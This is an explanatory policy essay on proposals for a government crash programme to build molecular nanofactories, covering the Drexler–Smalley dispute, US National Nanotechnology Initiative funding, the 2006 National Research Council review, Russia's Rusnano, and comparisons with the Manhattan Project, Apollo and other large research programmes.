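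The most important item on the forbidden list would be an unrestricted nanofactory. Anyone who had one could copy it, so the restrictions would have to hold everywhere and all the time. Phoenix listed a black market in nanofactories among the risks in the FAS Public Interest Report.

Phoenix and Treder also thought that a second, independent project would be easier than the first and more dangerous. Once the first project succeeded, everyone would know that the technology works, which would remove the doubt that had kept most scientists and funders away. The second group could also learn from whatever the first had published, sold or failed to protect. It would not have to copy the restrictions, and a group working for a rival state would have a good reason to leave them out.

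Suppose each programme has a 10 percent chance of letting an unrestricted factory escape, through theft or carelessness. With five independent programmes, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. The number of programmes might therefore matter, but this favours a Nanhattan Project only if the project stops the other four from starting. If it frightens rivals into starting their own, it raises the risk.

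Restrictions also don't have to depend on a single owner. Guidelines published by the Foresight Institute recommend building factories from specialised tools that are inherently incapable of copying themselves, and describe this approach as the simplest, most efficient and safest. If that is correct, most developers would choose it without being ordered to. But it would not stop a state that wanted rapid copying for military reasons, which is the case a Nanhattan Project is supposed to deal with.

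Smith described an older dispute about central control that had little to do with safety. The RAND Corporation, the Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences had all recommended a more unified approach to nanotechnology research. Critics of the existing arrangement thought too many agencies and companies were funding disconnected projects, which wasted money, duplicated work and slowed research. Opponents of central control answered that choosing favoured organisations would be "monocropping", the practice of planting a single crop, which leaves a farmer at risk of losing everything to one disease. They preferred as many independent efforts as possible, because one might succeed even if most failed.

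The opponents' point is strong when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each of Phoenix's four processes has a 20 percent chance of success, independently of the others. A programme that tries all four has a 59 percent chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 20 percent for a programme that picks one. A rich crash programme can try several approaches under one command, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of making bomb fuel. So "monocropping" is mainly an objection to a modest national programme that has to choose. But even a rich programme will miss any approach that its directors have not heard of or do not believe in, and Phoenix thought most of the possibilities had never been studied.

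Smith placed the options on a scale from a total ban to a fully coordinated national initiative. He thought neither extreme was likely or desirable and looked for a framework between them. He wanted a national policy, but he can't be counted as a supporter of a Nanhattan Project.

### A state or an international body is the right owner

The two owners in this premise are very different. Phoenix argued in 2003 that some sort of international administration would probably be necessary to control molecular manufacturing. Treder, writing for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), explained that by responsible nanotechnology CRN meant, first, preventing a new arms race and, second, preventing any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational corporation from having a monopoly. A successful American Nanhattan Project would have produced such a monopoly, at least for a while.

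A state might develop the technology first and hand it over later, but Joy's essay describes how a similar proposal for nuclear weapons failed. After the war, Oppenheimer worked on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which suggested that nations give up nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later. One failure does not prove that a handover is impossible, but it shows how hard it is to arrange once one country has the weapon and another is afraid of it.

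Drexler's argument for haste supports the case for a state programme, but he did not want the state to be in charge. In his 2001 letter he welcomed that private investment in nanotechnology already exceeded government spending, and he expected billions more. He praised the free market for bringing costs down. He wrote that governments, except perhaps in the military, are bad at anticipating emergencies because their incentives are too political and their time horizons too short. He thought that at best they can carry out policies that others have prepared.

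He also preferred openness to secrecy. He cited the fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September, whose passengers learned what had happened to the others and organised their own response in under two hours. He hoped that many people working together could build defences against the abuse of nanotechnology in the same way. The comparison does not carry over easily, because the passengers faced a few men they could see, while a defender against nanotechnology might face a weapon nobody had seen before. Phoenix thought attacking with nanofactories would be much easier than defending against them.

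That same month, according to Small Times' *Drexler Warns Terror Symposium* (2001), Drexler told a symposium on terrorism that extremely dangerous technologies need stewards who understand both their promise and their peril. A government department, a company or a charity might have or lack that understanding.

Private ownership has its own problems. Even Drexler worried that companies would use patents to turn publicly funded research into private monopolies, as he thought was happening with genes, and the Foresight Institute was working to change the rules. A company that sold nanofactories would also spread the technology quickly, while one that sold only their products would keep a power that CRN did not want anyone to have.

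Joy thought no owner would be good enough. He argued that controlling nuclear technology had been a simpler problem in 1945. People could separate its commercial uses from its military ones reasonably well, inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity, and governments could keep weapons research inside laboratories such as Los Alamos. Nanotechnology had so many commercial uses that he could not imagine anyone pursuing it only in national laboratories. He also thought small groups would eventually be able to misuse it with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials.

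His answer was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. As he described the reasoning, such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that develops them is mostly creating threats to itself. The same could be true of a nanofactory whose design fits on a disk.

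Joy admitted that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors would need access to companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strong code of ethics and to report violations even at high personal cost. The precedent of biological weapons is less encouraging than he made it sound, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against them and then secretly ran a large programme.

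Drexler's point about delay is also a serious objection to a ban. If better tools make a hidden project cheaper every year, the inspectors' job keeps getting harder, and they have to succeed indefinitely. Joy would presumably answer that the tools should be restricted as well, but they include computers, microscopes and methods of making DNA, which people need for medicine and much else.

### Fund a concentrated programme now

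Few of these people wanted a state programme. Jacobstein did recommend a Manhattan Project in 1992, but a peacetime, international one. Phoenix was making a prediction when he wrote in his 2005 paper that progress in the supporting technologies was increasing the possibility of "an all-out Manhattan Project-like effort" by some government or large corporation. He added that nobody could estimate how likely this was without knowing more about what the work required. By 2014 he feared such an effort. Counting all three statements as calls for a Nanhattan Project would overstate the idea's support.

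In the 2014 conversation, Phoenix contrasted the secret government programme with open development by "makers", a loose community of hobbyists and academics. His model was RepRap, a project Adrian Bowyer began in 2005 to design a 3D printer that could print the plastic parts for a copy of itself. Phoenix thought a philanthropist could hire a few scientists, such as a biochemist, a mechanical engineer and a condensed-matter physicist, to design cheap kits of molecular tools for hobby groups. He saw a reasonable chance that makers, given a good start, could build precise objects about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. He thought a nanofactory would take too many resources and too much coordination for them to produce one soon.

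He counted the slowness as an advantage. Society would have time to adjust, the work would have no military component, and no country would be likely to get far enough ahead to frighten the rest. According to GiveWell, this reversed his earlier position. By 2014 he seems to have worried more about war between states than about misuse by many small owners, which is the danger central control protects against. Open development makes war less likely by protecting against one state gaining an overwhelming lead.

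Open development does not, however, prevent a secret programme. A government could read everything the makers published and add the money and coordination they lacked. Phoenix was not certain of his new view, and suggested that a funder bring together experts to check whether a Manhattan-style programme would probably lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for the makers.

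A state that started a crash programme might also find it hard to stop. Joy recounts that shortly after Germany's defeat in 1945, some of the physicists felt that work on the bomb should perhaps stop, since the danger of a German bomb had gone. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the new United Nations should know that atomic weapons existed. Joy thought momentum was the more likely reason, because the first test was so near. A Nanhattan Project begun out of fear of a Chinese or Russian nanofactory might similarly continue after spies reported that neither country had one.

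The available cost estimates don't suggest an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Phoenix's 2005 paper gives no figure for molecular manufacturing, though it mentions in a note that IBM spent $5 billion developing its System/360 computers, presumably to show that a company can afford an enormous technical effort. Robert Freitas of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years*, expected a nanofactory to take twenty years and about $1 billion, an average of $50 million a year. The Manhattan Project took about four years and cost about 28 times Freitas's total in 2025 money.

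If Freitas's estimate is roughly right, the case for a state programme is weaker in one respect. Many governments and quite a few companies could pay $50 million a year, so the expense would not keep others from starting their own programmes. If his estimate is far too low, as estimates for machines that nobody has built often are, a government would be committing itself to an unknown sum. A crash programme might also cost much more than a twenty-year one.

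A state could begin more cheaply by funding smaller-scale research. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, though he did not promise that it would produce a nanofactory. The National Academy's review recommended funding experiments that could test the theoretical models, and Phoenix's 2005 paper called for a comparison of the different processes before anyone drew up a detailed plan. Such research would help settle whether molecular manufacturing is possible, on which the rest of the argument depends. It would carry some of the same danger as a larger programme, because everyone would learn of a good result. Phoenix expected that a group with a credible public claim to know how to build the technology could substantially speed up the whole industry.

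## What governments funded in the name of nanotechnology

The United States set up a large national nanotechnology programme, but nobody in it had the job of building an assembler. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000 and asked Congress for $495 million for its first year. Federal agencies were already spending $270 million a year on nanotechnology.

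Some of the language in the proposal could have come from Drexler. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), which went to Congress with the request, describes the essence of nanotechnology as the ability to work "atom by atom" to create large structures. Its list of possible breakthroughs includes building products up from atoms and molecules, materials ten times stronger than steel, solar cells twice as efficient, and a memory device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the Library of Congress. The administration needed exciting goals. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, quotes a Clinton official who had told *Scientific American* that officials need "cutting-edge, at-the-frontier things" to get more money from the people who make budgets.

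Clinton's spending plan was for conventional, long-term work rather than a crash programme. About 70 percent of the new money was for university research, and he warned that some of the goals might take twenty years or more. He said this was why the government should pay, since companies rarely wait that long for a return.

### Many agencies and no central budget

The NNI has never had its own funds. Sargent (2008), in the Congressional Research Service report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, explains how officials calculate its budget. Each agency proposes nanotechnology spending as part of its ordinary budget. The White House budget office reviews the plans, and Congress votes money to each agency separately. Officials then add up the nanotechnology parts and call the sum the NNI budget. For 2001, the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for $217 million and received $150 million,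 while the Department of Defense asked for $110 million and received $125 million. Nobody in the NNI could move money between the two agencies, whereas Groves could move it between methods of making bomb fuel.

The table shows total funding and funding for the four largest agencies, in millions of dollars not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2009 are Sargent's, and the later ones come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026). NIH stands for the National Institutes of Health.

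| Fiscal year | Total | NSF | Defense | Energy | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 464 | 150 | 125 | 88 | 40 |
| 2002 | 697 | 204 | 224 | 89 | 59 |
| 2003 | 863 | 221 | 322 | 134 | 78 |
| 2004 | 989 | 256 | 291 | 202 | 106 |
| 2005 | 1,200 | 335 | 352 | 208 | 165 |
| 2006 | 1,351 | 360 | 424 | 231 | 192 |
| 2007 | 1,425 | 389 | 450 | 236 | 215 |
| 2008 (estimate) | 1,491 | 389 | 487 | 251 | 226 |
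| 2009 (request) | 1,527 | 397 | 431 | 311 | 226 |
| 2024 | 2,248 | 453 | 374 | 470 | 765 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 2,122 | 404 | 361 | 448 | 762 |
| 2026 (request) | 1,449 | 131 | 394 | 368 | 459 |

The 2026 figure is the White House's request, and actual spending will probably be considerably higher. *The FY2026 Science Budget Is Signed* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress cut the NSF's overall budget by 3.4 percent instead of the proposed 57 percent, and increased the NIH's budget instead of making the proposed 40 percent cut.

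Sargent also breaks the money down by type of research. In 2008 about three quarters of it went to basic science, nanoscale materials, and nanoscale devices and systems. The category that sounds most like Drexler's goal, "nanomanufacturing", received $50 million, or 3.4 percent, but it covered reliable, affordable ways of producing nanoscale materials and devices in general. Keiper thought that most of what people called nanotechnology in 2003 was materials science, much of it the search for uses for very small particles. An NSF official had told Congress that photography was a form of nanotechnology.

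Congress wrote the programme into law with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which passed the House by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate without opposition. President Bush signed it on 3 December 2003. The Act authorised $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years. An authorisation only sets the amount that Congress may later vote, so agencies still had to request the money every year. The agencies left out of the Act, including the Department of Defense and the NIH, accounted for 46 percent of the spending in 2003. The Act also gave the NNI's small coordinating office a legal basis. In 2008 that office had $2.1 million, about 0.14 percent of the total it coordinated.

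The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress ordered in the Act, points out that the NNI is not strictly a research programme, because it gives no money to scientists. The reviewers thought it coordinated the agencies well but complained that the agencies did not report their nanotechnology spending consistently.

This makes the grand total hard to interpret. The National Science and Technology Council puts it at nearly $47 billion from 2001 through the 2026 request. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had put it at nearly $24 billion through the 2017 request, which leaves an average of more than $2.5 billion for each of the nine years since. Yet the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* called that year's request of $2.2 billion "an all-time record". About $5 billion in extra spending by a federal biomedical agency between 2020 and 2022,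 presumably on pandemic medicine, probably explains the discrepancy. The council leaves that money out of its chart of annual budgets. Even without it, the total is well above the Manhattan Project's cost of roughly $28 billion in 2025 dollars, but it is spread over a quarter of a century and thousands of separate projects.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

While the agencies were dividing up the money, two of the field's best-known advocates were arguing over whether an assembler was possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. In 1999 he told a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version of nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy".

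Smalley set out his reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. He assumed that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold and guide the atoms taking part in a reaction. Those fingers would be made of atoms too, so too few would fit around a site about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and fail to detach.

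Drexler answered in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003 with three further letters between the two men. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together, so nothing has to hold each atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out reactions and build proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

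Smalley readily accepted enzymes, because he thought they gave Drexler a worse problem. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and so cannot make anything unstable in water. Living things make wood and bone, but not steel, copper or crystals of silicon. An assembler that used enzymes could not make most of the materials in modern technology. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

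Drexler replied that enzymes had only been an example and that a nanofactory would contain none. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, so a chemist has to choose ones that will react only in the right place. A machine could use conveyors and positioning devices to keep a molecule away from every site except the right one. It could also hold two molecules in the best orientation while their natural vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, a machine could perform about a million steps a second as reliably as a computer's switches. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or try to make something else.

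Smalley's last letter disputed this final point. He agreed that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. Many atoms must move in coordination during a reaction, and an arm controls only a few of those movements. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably.

This was Smalley's best argument, and Drexler had no list of tested reactions to answer it with. But it implied that assemblers would be limited or very hard to design, whereas Smalley claimed they were impossible. Some of the evidence was already against him. The National Research Council later noted that the group of proteins that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. It also described an experiment in which researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic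 reaction. A factory would need far more than one reaction, but the experiment shows that a machine can do at least some chemistry without an enzyme.

In the opening letter of this exchange, Drexler compared his work to the physicists' calculations before the Manhattan Project and to studies of spaceflight before Sputnik. Spaceflight seems the closer match. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the correct basic equation for rocket flight in 1903, but Sputnik did not fly until 1957. Drexler could likewise be right about the physics and still be decades too early for a crash programme.

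The bomb calculations also had an effect because other experts checked and believed them. Drexler seems to have understood this, since he called for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing in both of his letters.

### How the dispute affected funding

Smalley had been a leading supporter of a national nanotechnology programme for about ten years, and he worried that frightening predictions would turn the public against it. Joy's essay had appeared in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of nanomachines that kills people, in 2002. If assemblers were impossible, the public had no reason to fear them. Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with false claims, and argued that the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research. He wrote that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would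 be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

He also criticised the way the government organised the work. Molecular manufacturing was an engineering goal, he wrote, and "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve it. Someone had to design the whole system and then coordinate the development of its parts, because parts made separately, however good, might not fit together into a working machine. This is the closest Drexler came to asking for a Nanhattan Project, and it is hard to reconcile with the distrust of government in his 2001 letter to Foresight's members. However, he wanted the engineering effort to supplement existing research, and he thought the review should come first.

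Smalley was probably not the reason assemblers were absent from the federal budget. Staff from several agencies had been meeting to discuss their nanoscale research since November 1996, and they finished the first draft of a plan in August 1999. The letters appeared two days before Bush signed the 2003 Act, when the NNI was in its fourth year and its pattern of spending was well established. Smalley's 1999 testimony was early enough to have had some influence, but the agencies would probably have funded materials, chemistry and electronics without his encouragement, because they were already doing so.

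Keiper offered other explanations for why mainstream researchers kept their distance from Drexler. They feared that his talk of wonders and disasters would make their own modest work look fantastic or hazardous. Many also knew little about his work, which did not fit into any one discipline. Nobody knew how to make an assembler, which would have been reason enough for a committee to reject a grant application. Keiper thought an assembler would make an excellent "grand challenge" for the government, but he could not find a prominent person in Washington arguing for Drexler's ideas.

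The dispute probably mattered more after 2003. Marblestone later told Open Philanthropy that the field's reputation kept researchers away. That reputation probably suffered when a Nobel laureate called the field's central idea a fantasy.

### The 2006 review

Drexler's proposal got an indirect review. In the 2003 Act, Congress had asked the National Research Council to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible as a way of manufacturing materials and devices. In self-assembly, molecules form an ordered structure by themselves, as water molecules do when water freezes. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's proposal, in which a machine puts each molecule in its place. The committee found that self-assembly was clearly feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and medical sensors. It then chose to consider more broadly whether anyone could build complex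 systems of many parts with molecular precision.

They thought simple self-assembly would not be enough because it cannot correct errors. If each part has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that a product with n parts is perfect is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). If p is one in a million, a product with a thousand parts will be perfect 99.9 percent of the time, one with a million parts only 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million parts almost never. Cells and factories avoid this by removing faulty parts before the next stage or by restricting how the parts can move. Drexler had proposed similar remedies, including designs that would keep working when some components failed.

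The committee also looked at how well researchers could control single atoms. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois had covered silicon with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick and used a fine probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. In 2004 scientists working on an Australian quantum computer used this method to put single atoms of phosphorus at selected sites in a silicon crystal. The committee concluded that no fundamental physical barrier prevented making patterns at this scale, but saw a "vast gulf" between such slow, difficult experiments and a chip factory. Factories at the time could make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee estimated that if that width halved every five years, industry would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years, in the mid-2040s.

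A nanofactory would have to do much more than make patterns on a chip. To produce large objects cheaply, it would have to make very few errors, work very fast and waste almost no energy. The committee acknowledged that Drexler and others had given technical arguments that such machines could meet these requirements. It found no specific flaw in the arguments, but thought nobody could reliably predict how the machines would perform.

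The committee called the theoretical studies "visionary engineering analysis", according to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The committee recommended small experiments to test whether important principles or components worked, preferably experiments that would be useful even if nobody ever built a nanofactory. The Foresight Institute, which had wanted government money for this work for years, thought the committee's report was quite good compared with earlier ones from Washington.

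The review did not support Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, but it also gave the government no reason to start the coordinated engineering effort Drexler wanted. In 1941, the British calculation had given officials an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. The equivalent for assemblers would have been an error rate and a speed that a director could rely on, and the committee could not provide either in 2006.

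### Russia's state corporation

The Russian government concentrated its nanotechnology funding in one organisation. In 2007 it gave a new state corporation, later called Rusnano, 130 billion roubles, nearly four times the NNI's annual budget at the time. Rusnano also had a single head with political influence, who from 2008 to 2020 was Anatoly Chubais. He had run the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s.

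Rusnano operated mostly as an investment fund and did not set out to build an assembler. It bought stakes in companies that made solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and carbon nanotubes. It also planned a factory near Moscow for flexible plastic displays but dropped the idea. Some of the companies survived, but by late 2021 Rusnano was in such financial trouble that it had to negotiate with its creditors.

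People who likened the corporation to the Manhattan Project were right that both had large budgets and central control. But Groves could judge every plant by whether it would help produce a bomb, while Chubais had no such test because almost anything with a nanometre-sized component counted as nanotechnology.

### Did anyone try it?

Supporters of molecular manufacturing can fairly say that neither country tried their idea. The $47 billion was therefore not a test that molecular manufacturing failed. Freitas's estimate implies spending $50 million a year, about 3.5 percent of the NNI's 2007 budget. The United States could have paid for this without a crash programme or cutting much else.

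Critics reply that a crash programme needs known science to start from, and that this field did not have it. The 2006 review mostly supports them. Its committee left open whether the machines could ever work well enough, which is a reason to fund research but not yet factories.

But this reply does not explain why so little of the research happened. The experiments the committee recommended would have been cheap, and they were the obvious way to settle the argument between Drexler and Smalley. Yet if Phoenix's 2014 estimate of $1 million a year worldwide was right, almost nobody was funding them. Supporters have a much stronger complaint about this neglect than about the lack of a Nanhattan Project.

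The last twenty years are still slight evidence against the optimists. Microscopes, computers and protein design methods have improved greatly, and much of that progress would help anyone trying to build an assembler. If the problem were as close to being solved as Phoenix thought in 2003, a university group or a company might have built a simple assembler by now. As of 2026, no one has publicly demonstrated one that can copy itself, let alone a nanofactory.

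The field that kept the name "nanotechnology" has done well. The results in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's 2026 brochure include brighter screens, transparent sunscreen, more sensitive medical tests and computer chips with hundreds of billions of transistors. The 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three scientists for developing metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can store gases or collect water from dry air. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds of these crystals, whose atoms sit in a precise, repeating pattern. But chemists make them by mixing ingredients and letting the structure form, which is much closer to the self-assembly in the 2003 Act than to Drexler's machines.

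The NNI may become even less like a project with a single goal. In 2025 the National Academies recommended that Congress rename it the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and focus it on the instruments, laboratories and staff that researchers in many fields share.

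## When crash programmes succeed and when they fail

Neither the United States nor Russia tried a crash programme to build an assembler, so evidence about how one would have gone has to come from other fields. Supporters of a Nanhattan Project usually pointed to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme, both of which succeeded. Other large government programmes, to fight cancer, reduce dependence on foreign oil and build intelligent computers, had much more mixed results. Some economists also think the two successes are poor models for most problems. *Technology policy and global warming* (Mowery, Nelson and Martin, 2010) made that case about climate change, but much of it applies to any technology that many different people would have to adopt.

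### What a government can add

A firm that pays for research bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a project would cost $100 million and be worth $500 million to society, but the firm would earn only $80 million because competitors would copy the results. The firm would lose $20 million, so it would not start the project, even though society would gain a net $400 million. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out this case for public funding around 1960.

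The argument would be unusually strong for a nanofactory, because the machine could make copies of itself. Unless the designers found a way to prevent copying, a company might sell only a few nanofactories before its customers began supplying everyone else.

Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that a crisis calls for more than this standard framework, because crisis research has different aims. One difference is that speed matters more. If a pandemic costs a country $100 billion a month, a vaccine that ends it a month early is worth about that much to the country. But the manufacturer would mostly be selling the same doses a month sooner, so it has little reason to spend billions to finish earlier.

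A government can also promise to buy the result. Suppose a company must build a $500 million plant before it knows whether its vaccine works, and it estimates a 40 percent chance that it does. To break even on average, the company needs a successful vaccine to earn $1.25 billion. If there is also only a 50 percent chance that anyone will still want the vaccine by then, it needs $2.5 billion. A firm government order removes the doubt about demand and brings the figure back to $1.25 billion. If the government pays for the plant as well, the company risks very little.

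The taxpayer takes on those risks instead. This can be worthwhile when delay is harmful, but officials may pay for something nobody needs.

### Several routes at once

A crash programme can try several methods at once. If there are three ways to build something, each with an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 percent.

A patient government could get the same 78 percent chance of success by trying the methods one after another. Suppose each takes two years and $1 billion to test. The government stops as soon as one works, so on average it tests 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 methods, which takes 3.9 years and costs $1.96 billion. Testing all three together takes two years and costs $3 billion. On average, the crash programme costs about $1 billion more and finishes about 1.9 years sooner.

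The number of methods worth trying depends on the value of success. The nth method raises the chance of success by 0.4 × 0.6^(n−1), which is 14.4 percentage points for the third and 8.6 for the fourth. If success is worth $10 billion, the third method adds $1.44 billion of expected value, more than its $1 billion cost, but the fourth adds only $0.86 billion. If success is worth $100 billion, the government should try eight. A war can raise the value of success enough to justify duplication that would look wasteful in an ordinary research budget.

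This all assumes that the methods fail for separate reasons. Suppose instead that they all depend on one missing discovery, which has a 50 percent chance of being made in time, and that each method has an 80 percent chance of working if it is. Each method still has a 40 percent chance (0.5 × 0.8), but without the discovery they all fail.

| Number of methods | Chance that at least one works, if they are independent | Chance that at least one works, if all need the same discovery |
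|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | just under 50% |
| 5 | 92% | just under 50% |

Trying more methods cannot raise the chance in the last column above 50 percent. A government in that position would do better to fund research on the missing discovery before building anything large.

The Manhattan Project's methods of making bomb fuel had risks of failure that were fairly close to independent. They all relied on fission, but experimenters had already demonstrated it, and the remaining engineering problems differed between methods.

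Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* describes the Manhattan Project's use of several approaches as the model for Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Officials backed six main vaccine candidates, two of each of three kinds, but all six targeted the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If targeting the spike protein had not protected people, all six would have failed. Earlier work on related coronaviruses gave researchers good reason to expect that it would protect them.

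Researchers have tried to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success. In a study of that search, quoted by Mowery and colleagues, Wilson, Post and Srinivas thought a centralised "mission mode" was appropriate only when the way forward is relatively clear and the development work is intrinsically large. They warned that central decisions can suppress new strategies when the best path is unclear.

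Phoenix's four processes for molecular manufacturing use different chemistry, but they all need a tool that can place molecules reliably enough to make a working copy of itself. Since nobody had shown that such a tool was possible, a Nanhattan Project might have gained much less from funding all four at once than it would have if the routes had been independent.

### Wrong choices, scarce people and bad timing

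Large budgets can also make mistakes harder to correct. In *Technology Policy and Global Warming*, a commentary on the paper by Mowery and colleagues, Hargadon (2010) warned that with government spending on new energy technologies heading towards $70 billion, officials might pick technological winners too early and deter private investors. An investor with a promising alternative may well give up if a government backs a rival method, even if the alternative is better.

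The supply of skilled people is another limit. Suppose a field has 1,000 qualified researchers and a government doubles the money for their salaries. If only 100 more people can qualify in the first year, average pay could rise by about 82 percent (2 divided by 1.1) while the amount of work rises by only 10 percent. Some of the new researchers would come from other useful projects. Gross and Sampat's *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* lists disruption to the rest of the research system among the main trade-offs in a crisis.

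The Manhattan Project partly avoided this problem because most of its money went to building and running plants. Groves needed a few thousand scientists and engineers with rare skills, but he could recruit and train construction workers and machine operators much more quickly. Extra money would help less in a programme that mainly lacks good ideas about chemistry.

A sudden budget cut can also do harm. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and over the next four years its funding fell by more than 10 percent. Mowery and colleagues cite research showing that students who had entered the field during the boom found fewer grants and jobs when they finished their doctorates.

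Some programmes last too long for the opposite reason. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) point out in *Public R&D and social challenges* that defence research, and especially the large purchases that follow it, creates political constituencies that want the spending to continue. Voters who work in a weapons factory, for example, may want it to stay open even if the weapon is no longer needed. They thought the Manhattan Project and Apollo, by contrast, ended once their technical objectives were met. This is only partly true of the Manhattan Project, since the new Atomic Energy Commission took over its plants and laboratories and kept making bombs.

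### Seven programmes compared

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a report for the US Congress, compared the two famous successes with energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. In the table, the costs of these three programmes are in 2008 dollars, and the other costs are not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Goal | Science at the start | Main user of the result | Cost | Result |
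|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb | Fission demonstrated, but no plant for making the fuel | US military | $22 billion | Working bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | Land people on the Moon and bring them back | Physics of spaceflight well understood | US space agency | $98 billion | Six landings, the first in 1969 |
| War on cancer, from 1971 | A cure for cancer | Causes of most cancers poorly understood | Doctors and patients | About $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | Better treatments, but no general cure |
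| US energy research, 1974–2008 | Clean, affordable and reliable energy | Many technologies at different stages | Companies and households | $118 billion | Some useful technologies, but continued reliance on oil |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason with stored knowledge | Methods that worked on small problems | Computer companies and their customers | About $400 million | Working research machines with few buyers |
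| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for military use | Programs that worked in narrow fields | US military | About $1 billion | Better components, but no general machine intelligence |
| Operation Warp Speed, from 2020 | Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests | Main vaccine technologies well advanced | US government, which bought the doses | $18 billion | Two vaccines in use by the end of 2020 |

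Money alone does not explain these results. Energy research cost more in total than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Its funding was highest from 1975 to 1980, when it averaged $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average and well above the Manhattan Project's $4 billion.

The country was much richer by then, however, so energy research was a smaller commitment. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), while energy research took 0.1 percent. The peak shares of federal spending were 1 percent for the Manhattan Project, 2.2 percent for Apollo and 0.5 percent for energy research. Stine gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, but her percentages fit 1945 better. If the project took 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, federal spending must have been about 40 percent of GDP, which was true in 1945 but not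 in 1946.

The American economy was roughly $30 trillion in 2025, and 0.4 percent of that would be $120 billion a year, roughly four times the Manhattan Project's entire cost, adjusted for inflation. Operation Warp Speed's $18 billion was a little under 0.1 percent of American GDP in 2020, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative's budget in 2007 was about 0.01 percent.

The Manhattan Project also had unusual freedom to exceed its early budgets. In February 1944 congressional leaders let the War Department spend essentially without limit on the project, although they knew almost nothing about it. The director of a peacetime programme would normally have to defend such overruns in public every year.

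#### Clear goals and threats

Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had come home from the Moon. Stine found no comparable test for energy research, where officials wanted diverse energy sources, commercial success and environmental protection. These goals sometimes conflict. For example, coal might reduce a country's dependence on foreign oil but worsen pollution.

A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" had seven technical goals, including cheap solar power, nuclear fusion, and a biofuel costing no more than 105 percent as much as the equivalent amount of petrol. The original Manhattan Project did not have to make a bomb that could compete with conventional explosives on price. The House of Representatives rejected the energy plan by 256 votes to 172.

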